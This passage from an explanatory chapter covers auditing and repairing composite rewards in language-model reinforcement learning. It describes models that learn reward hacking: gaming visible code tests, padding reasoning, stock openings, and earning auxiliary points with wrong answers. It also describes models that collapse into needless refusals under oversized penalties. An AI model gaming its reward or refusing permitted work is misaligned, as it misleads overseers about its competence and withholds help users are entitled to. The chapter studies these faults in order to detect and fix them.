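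The evaluation included an extra criterion that penalised needless refusals, such as reporting that a profile names no role when it clearly does. The training criteria did not cover this, so a model could have learned to refuse needlessly without losing reward.

A good score on one measurement can hide a worse fault. For example, a model that writes almost nothing never repeats itself. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sets a useful example by pairing measures of a fault with measures of usefulness. For summaries, it reports length and overlap with a reference summary. For code, it reports how often a model games the visible tests and how often its programs pass hidden ones.

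### How accuracy can hide a constant verdict

Suppose 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. The table compares three screeners:

| Screener | Accepted | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everybody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Accepts 50 people at random | 50 | 47.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 90.5% |
| Finds most suitable applicants | 100 | 10 | 60 | 93.0% |

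The screener that rejects everybody has the highest accuracy but finds no suitable applicants. An audit can detect this by comparing its acceptance rate, 0%, with the true share of suitable applicants, 5%. This check alone is not enough, because the random screener accepts exactly 5% and would pass.

Balanced accuracy solves both problems. It is the average of the accuracy on suitable applicants and the accuracy on unsuitable ones, and it is 50% for the first two screeners and about 87% for the third. The separate error counts are still necessary, because of two models with the same balanced accuracy, one can mostly reject suitable applicants and the other mostly accept unsuitable ones. In the test of the résumé screener by Jain and colleagues, for example, every remaining error was a false rejection.

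### Repetition and stock phrases in published audits

Motwani and colleagues measured repeated n-grams in stories by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The repetition score was 11.5 for the original model and 13.6 after training on a fixed rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies to each story. The score was 7.5 with the researchers' method, which introduces the criteria gradually and compares stories in pairs.

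Some stories by the model trained on the fixed rubric also contained stray tokens. In one, meaningless characters appeared in place of the length of a reporter's career. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, still preferred this model's stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. A developer who relied on that preference alone would have missed the rise in repetition.

A fault can also be visible only across many outputs. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on a reward model's score, and the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. One such reply is harmless and would not raise a repetition score computed separately for each output. In their story-writing experiment, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

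Such habits can spread to text that the reward model never scores. The share of the story model's reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. On an outside counselling benchmark, the other model's score fell from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 late in training, while its reward kept rising. The largest decline was in how natural and unrepetitive the replies were.

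In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o read responses in batches to find shared patterns, scoring each batch for odd tokens and for templated style. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", continued with a phrase such as "I must inform you", and then changed direction with "However". Many of these responses were truthful, so checking only for truthfulness would not have revealed the template.

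An audit can also reduce suspicion. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with a reward of 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers checked its outputs on 1,319 school maths problems for padding:

| Outputs | Average lines of reasoning | Share of lines with arithmetic |
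|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.47 | 63% |
| Incorrect | 5.51 | 51% |

The correct answers had both more lines and more arithmetic, which one would not expect if the model had simply been adding empty lines. The researchers conclude that this simplest form of padding is unlikely but that subtler forms remain possible. This test would not detect pointless arithmetic, for example. Comparing the outputs with those from before training would show whether the reward had lengthened the reasoning.

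### Recording how the model reached its answer

Verma's audit suite for search agents records each rollout's queries, retrieved documents, reward components and the type of any failure. These records show whether the model searched, whether it used what it found, and whether it changed its query after a failed search. Verma argues that the reward cannot be used to detect its own exploitation, because exploitation raises it.

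The records can also reveal faults in the scoring. In one example, the model answers a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with a sentence that begins "Ouagadougou is the capital". The exact-match score is 0, and the record labels the failure as imprecise extraction of the answer. Verma found this to be the main type of failure on one dataset, while on another the searches failed to find facts about obscure subjects. The chapter does not give counts for either type.

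In Verma's sample code, the same function extracts the searches and passages from the output, computes the reward and writes the audit record. An extraction error would therefore affect both the reward and the audit. Verma's records include the full text and the version numbers of the reward and extraction code, so a developer can reanalyse old outputs after fixing such an error. Verma recommends logging every output during evaluation, but only a sample during training if the volume is too high.

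### How many outputs are enough?

If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no fault:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Outputs without the fault | Upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
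| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The sample size that matters is the number of outputs in which the fault could have occurred. If only 5% of 300 applicants are suitable, only 15 outputs could contain a false rejection. Even if none do, the false rejection rate could still be as high as 18%. The samples also need to come from different prompts, because 30 answers to each of 10 prompts are weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

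Comparing two rates takes more outputs than estimating one. An auditor needs about 585 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Small tests can also make a chosen checkpoint look too good. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

Small samples can be useful if the auditor takes them repeatedly. Baldo and colleagues examined 32 rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts, every five training steps, and kept a suspected pattern only if it appeared for at least two prompts. If a pattern affects 5% of rollouts independently, one such sample would meet that threshold about 47% of the time, so repeated checks would probably catch the pattern soon.

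### Checking the judge

A language-model judge can read thousands of outputs, but it may miss the same flaws as the training reward. Using a different model family and different criteria reduces this risk. The result can also depend on whether the judge scores outputs or compares them directly. Claude 4.5 Opus gave Motwani and colleagues' final model a slightly lower average score than the original (40.0 against 40.8), yet chose its stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

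Baldo and colleagues scored the counselling benchmark with the same language model that wrote the penalties for their method, which could have favoured that method, so they repeated the scoring with two other models. Training on the reward model alone still lowered the score, from 3.85 to 3.59 with one and from 3.90 to 3.40 with the other. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, although all three could share a bias.

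Human readers can also check the outputs. In Motwani and colleagues' study, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order. They preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. They did not compare the new method with training on the fixed rubric, so their judgments do not confirm that part of the automated evaluation.

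Human readers also disagree about subjective qualities. Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 for experts judging creative writing. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and if there are two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.6 means that two readers agree 80% of the time. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly about model responses even when they share a rubric. An audit therefore needs several readers per output to judge subjective qualities, though one may be enough to decide whether the model refused.

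Human checks can also correct a judge's estimate of how common a fault is. Suppose a judge flags 8% of outputs as needless refusals. People read 100 flagged outputs and confirm 70, then read 200 unflagged outputs and find 4 that the judge missed. The corrected rate is

0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.074, or 7.4%

This is close to the judge's 8% only because the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, where the estimate depends on four cases, so further human reading should focus on those outputs.

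## How can a faulty composite reward be repaired?

The right repair depends on the fault. Halving an oversized penalty may stop a model from refusing everything, but it won't stop a model from earning points for correct formatting while giving wrong answers. Any repair can introduce a new fault, so the developer needs to repeat the component checks and the output audit after each change.

### A penalty out of proportion

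The most direct way to choose the size of a penalty is to measure all outcomes in one unit. Suppose a right answer saves a support team 5 minutes, a wrong one wastes 50, and a refusal changes nothing. If the reward for a right answer is 1, the penalty for a wrong one should be 10.

Even a penalty that matches the real cost can cause a collapse if the model is not yet good enough to answer under it. For this case, Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a smaller penalty and raising it during training. The earlier model that was right on 98% of the easier questions and 62% of the harder ones shows why this could work. The table gives its average reward for answering:

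| Penalty | Easier half | Harder half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.92 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −3.18 | −1.20 |

With a penalty of 10, answering loses reward on average, and Che and colleagues found that such a loss can push a model towards refusing easy questions too. With a penalty of 3, answering still gains reward on average, but not on the harder half of the questions, so the model can learn to decline those first. When the penalty is then raised to 10, the model receives an average reward of 0.78 on each question it still answers.

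The evidence for raising the penalty gradually is indirect. The puzzle-solving model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 still did well when scored with a penalty of 20, so it would have been a good starting point for training at 20. A schedule can also fail. If the penalty rises before the model can tell the two halves apart, the collapse is only delayed. If training ends before the penalty reaches its full size, the model answers more often than the real harm of wrong answers justifies.

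A developer can also cap the total penalty. This stops several small faults from adding up to a very large deduction, but capping the penalty for errors also limits how strongly the reward can encourage caution. If a right answer earns 1 and an error loses at most 1, answering has a positive expected reward whenever the model is more than 50% confident, however harmful the errors are.

### What a floor at zero erases

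Where the limit applies also matters. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, applied it to the total reward, which could not fall below zero. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earned 1. For other outputs, a judge model checked for five solution steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. An output without a final answer in the required box lost 0.5, and one that repeated itself without reaching the answer lost 0.3.

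| Steps completed | With a boxed wrong answer | Without a box, no floor | Without a box, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An unboxed output that completes four steps therefore earns no more than one that completes none. If a GRPO group consists of one unboxed output from each of the first four rows, all four advantages are zero. Without the floor, they would be −1.26, −0.48, +0.29 and +1.45, and the model would learn to make more progress even while still getting the format wrong.

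The floor did not prevent learning in this experiment. The model's success rate, measured over 128 attempts, rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. But the floor only affects outputs that incur a penalty, so it would do the most harm to a model that often breaks the format rule.

A simple alternative is to multiply the partial credit of an unboxed output by 0.5 instead of subtracting 0.5. The five rows would then earn 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.175 and 0.30, which keeps their order without going below zero. But an output with no progress would receive no format penalty.

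### Extra components that pay without a right answer

When a model collects easy points with wrong answers, the developer can make those points depend on correctness. Verma did this for the search agent whose reward had risen while its accuracy fell. The new formula was

reward = f1 + f1 × σ(f1) × auxiliary terms

Here f1 is the agent's word-overlap score for correctness, from 0 to 1, and σ is the same function as before, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The auxiliary terms are the grounding score minus the three penalties, each with its weight. If they add up to 0.2, the result is:

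| f1 | Gate, f1 × σ(f1) | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.70 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.20 | 1.146 |

A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for being well grounded or economical.

This smooth gate works better than a switch that is either open or closed because it gives partly right answers some credit for good behaviour, so the rollouts in a group get more distinct rewards. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that cannot be why it helps, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. The σ factor only rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so multiplying the auxiliary terms by f1 alone would have a similar effect.

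The gate also removes the penalties for wrong answers. A wrong answer earns zero whether it follows one search or twelve repetitive ones, so the reward does not discourage extra searches on questions the model fails. For right answers, the penalties must be kept small. If they exceed the grounding score by more than about 1.37, even a perfect answer earns less than zero, and therefore less than a wrong one.

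Verma reports that the gate ended the reward hacking and gave better results than the plain sum. The ablation table describes this comparison only in words, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### When almost nothing is correct

A gate fails when the model hardly ever produces a right answer. If only 1% of its answers overlap with the reference, about 92% of groups of eight contain no such answer, and every rollout in those groups earns zero. Under the plain sum, the rollouts would still differ in grounding and cost. Verma therefore describes the gate as a remedy for reward hacking but not for this cold start, and recommends doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

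In an experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model reached 10.2% when rewarded only for the right answer and 92.2% when it also earned partial credit for each step. They made later steps worth more than earlier ones because equal credit might teach a model to complete a few steps and stop. The experiment used a single problem with a hand-made list of steps, and most tasks would not offer such an accurate guide.

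Partial credit also rewards outputs that fail. In another run, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer. Its average reward then rose to about 0.6, the most an output could receive without the right answer, although the model never solved the problem. They reasonably see this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps, but a developer watching only the reward would have thought that it was solving the problem more often.

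### Easy components that crowd out the hard one

In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, normalising each component separately recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers' own remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training according to three signals:

- **Shortfall** is high for a component whose average score is below the average of all components.
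- **Volatility** is high for a component whose scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- **Progress** raises the weight of a component that has stopped improving or is getting worse.

With softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive, the default formulas for a component with average μ and standard deviation s are

shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all components − μ))

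volatility = 1 + s/μ

progress = softplus(−5 × recent change in μ)

AMRP multiplies the three values for each component and rescales the products so that the weights average 1. The averages from step 35 of the failed run, just before accuracy collapsed, show the effect. This calculation assumes that format and length have equal averages, that all scores are 0 or 1, and that none of the averages has just changed:

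| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.258 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Shortfall | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Volatility | 2.70 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Progress | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weight | 2.09 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the earlier comparison of long attempts with quick guesses, 37% of long attempts must finish in time under these weights, down from 70%.

Average accuracy was 60.7% with AMRP, 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training. However, AMRP scored lower than fixed weights on format (70.2 versus 94.4) and length (69.3 versus 94.2). On the AIME problems, the hardest set, fewer than half of the outputs had the right format. AMRP is therefore a good remedy if correct answers matter most, but a poor one if a program discards every badly formatted output.

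The evidence that all three signals are necessary is weaker. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points. But in another run, the researchers changed only the starting weights, and accuracy was 57.4%, 3.3 points lower than in the main run. Under its default settings, AMRP replaces the starting weights after the first step. If that run used the defaults, the change should have had little effect, and much of the drop from removing a signal could also be chance. The 23-point gain over fixed weights is far too large to explain this way.

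AMRP can also give too much weight to a component whose scores stay low because it is faulty. If a checker accepts only 1% of right answers, AMRP raises its weight as though the model had neglected that component. Penalties need rescaling before they enter the formulas, which Yuan and colleagues designed for scores where higher is better. A raw penalty with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a volatility of −2, and its weight could turn negative, which would reward the behavior it was meant to penalize.

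Llama's correctness score on the open-ended ELI5 questions, which had fallen with fixed weights, rose from 21.7 to 65.3 with AMRP. The model's answers may have improved that much, but it may instead have learned to raise its automatic score without answering more correctly, so the outputs are worth auditing.

### Faults that no gain should offset

In any weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset a fault. Some faults should not be offset this way. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to talk to simulated dementia patients. They argue that progress on a care task cannot make up for unsafe advice or coercion. Strict rules also make sense for less serious requirements. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an advertising slogan of at most 15 words. Their writing reward model gave a 16-word slogan 9.0 and a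 valid one 8.9, but the client cannot use the longer one.

Strict penalties are safest when the model can easily avoid the fault and still do the task. Ichihara and colleagues applied a penalty of 10 to translations in the wrong language, and these soon became rare. Strict penalties cause problems when the model can reliably avoid them only by refusing.

RLMR calculates the smallest penalty that gives every rule-breaking output a negative advantage. Suppose k of the n outputs in a group break a rule, and the best of them has a writing score of m. After a penalty of δ on each, that output must be at least γ below the new group mean:

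m − δ ≤ (sum of scores − kδ)/n − γ

Solving for the penalty gives

δ ≥ (n × m + n × γ − sum of scores) / (n − k)

In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the adjusted scores are 8, 4 and 3 and the advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. The update therefore discourages the third text, which is dull but valid, twice as strongly as the one that breaks the rule.

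The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compare this rule with other rewards. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two tests measure how well a model follows instructions:

| Training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
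| RLMR without resampling | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The full RLMR method also discards uninformative groups and samples new ones. This step accounts for most of its advantage over the equal-weight average in writing quality, while the penalty rule accounts for most of its advantage in following instructions. However, for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLMR scored lower on ComplexBench than the equal-weight average (52.4% versus 53.9%).

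RLMR has the same weakness as the gate when success is rare. If every output breaks a rule, no finite penalty satisfies the condition, and Liao and colleagues discard the group. If only one output complies, it gets the highest possible advantage even if it is useless. Suppose seven good texts score 8 each but break a rule, and the eighth output is a refusal that scores 1 and passes the check. With γ at 0.5, the penalty is 11, the seven texts fall to −3, and the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65. The rule check therefore needs to treat a needless refusal as a violation. False alarms are also harmful, because a good output that the checker wrongly flags is certain to get a negative advantage.

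Song and colleagues apply their safety rule after normalisation. A safe conversation keeps its ordinary advantage, and an unsafe one gets a fixed advantage of −λ. If every conversation in a group is unsafe, training still discourages all of them, whereas GRPO's normalisation would cancel a penalty they all shared. However, the fixed penalty doesn't show the model what to do instead.

They also state that every unsafe conversation ranks below every safe one, but this is guaranteed only if λ is above 5. The ordinary advantage is the sum of five rank scores between −1 and +1, so it can be as low as −5. With λ at 1, a safe conversation that ranked last on all five would get −5, while an unsafe one would get only −1.

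### Constraints with learned multipliers

A constraint sets a required level for a component and lets training find the weight that achieves it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use a weight called a Lagrange multiplier for each constrained component. After each batch, the multiplier changes by

learning rate × (required average − current average)

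but never falls below zero. If the required safety average is 0.95, the current one is 0.90 and the learning rate is 1, the multiplier rises by 0.05. If safety later reaches 0.97, the multiplier falls by 0.02 per batch. The developer chooses a level of safety instead of guessing what weight will produce it.

The researchers used constraints mainly to stop individual reward components from rising too far. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. As either reward rose, an independent evaluation score first improved and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best level for each changed when both were considered together. The researchers therefore tried constraints that hold each reward exactly at its best level, using multipliers that can become negative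 when the reward exceeds that level. They report that constraints improved the evaluation score, which was an average of automatic measures of wording and variety rather than a human judgement.

Finding those levels requires measuring true quality repeatedly, either over several training runs or during one run that searches for the levels.

A more basic problem is that these constraints apply to averages, so a model can satisfy them and still sometimes commit a fault that must never occur. If safety is scored 0 or 1, a model that gives a dangerous response 5% of the time meets a required average of 0.95. The earlier mixture of useless and unsafe responses, which averaged 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety, would also satisfy a minimum of 0.4 on each.

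Setting the requirement to 1 does not solve this. If the safety checker wrongly flags 2% of good responses, the average cannot reach 1 while the model gives useful answers, so the multiplier and the penalty it applies keep growing. Refusing may then become the best policy again. Developers who use constraints should therefore watch for multipliers that grow steadily.

### Faults that appear only during training

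Nobody can write a penalty in advance for a habit they did not foresee. Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues tested on counselling and story writing, adds penalties while training is under way. The language model that regularly searches the rollouts for suspicious patterns can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks every rollout against all current penalties, and the reward becomes

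reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty that no longer applies to any sampled rollout drops out of the list.

With Dynalize, the score on the outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. With the reward model alone, it peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39. On story writing, the late average was 60.8 with Dynalize and 56.0 without it.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They trained a new one on about 30,000 original comparisons and about 15,000 added ones that favoured responses without the bad habits. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new, so a one-off correction was not enough in this case.

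Dynalize risks new misweighting because every penalty subtracts 0.5. The penalized faults range from stock openings to poor content, so a reply that begins with "Okay" loses as much as one with a serious clinical fault. Penalties also add up: replies from the counselling model trained without them would have triggered more than four on average, a deduction of over 2 points, when the average reward-model score was about 1. Baldo and colleagues subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of these deductions directly affects the update.

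The same 0.5 penalty applied to stories, where reward-model scores averaged about 12. The averages are a good reason to compare the spread of scores within groups for stories and counselling before using one value for both. They do not prove that the penalty was too weak for stories or too strong for counselling, because only that spread determines how much a penalty matters.

In these experiments the overall effect was positive, and the counselling model improved on all five parts of the benchmark. The list of penalties tended to grow during training, though, so a longer run could add so many that a bland reply earns the highest reward. Capping the total deduction and penalising serious faults more heavily would reduce this risk. Dynalize also reacts only after a habit has appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose as it had without Dynalize until the list included a penalty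 for that opening.

### Training less on a faulty reward

A smaller learning rate, fewer training steps or a stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so a faulty reward is less likely to do harm. Jain and colleagues relied partly on this when they adjusted the training settings as well as the penalties for their résumé screener.

Stopping early can recover much of the loss. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, keeping the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45 points between that run's late average and Dynalize's. But they could identify that checkpoint only with the outside benchmark, because the reward was still rising. The right time to stop can also be brief, as in the failed mathematics run, where accuracy fell by almost two thirds in five steps. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that different components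 stop being useful at different levels, so with several components there may be no right time to stop.

A strong KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 kept the model from refusing almost everything. But suppose the same model starts out giving two kinds of answer equally often, and one kind earns one point more reward. At the optimum, the better kind would make up almost all of the answers with β at 0.1, but only 73% with β at 1.

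The reward is also still wrong, so the fault can return when someone uses a stronger algorithm or trains the model for longer, as happened in Pan and colleagues' video game.
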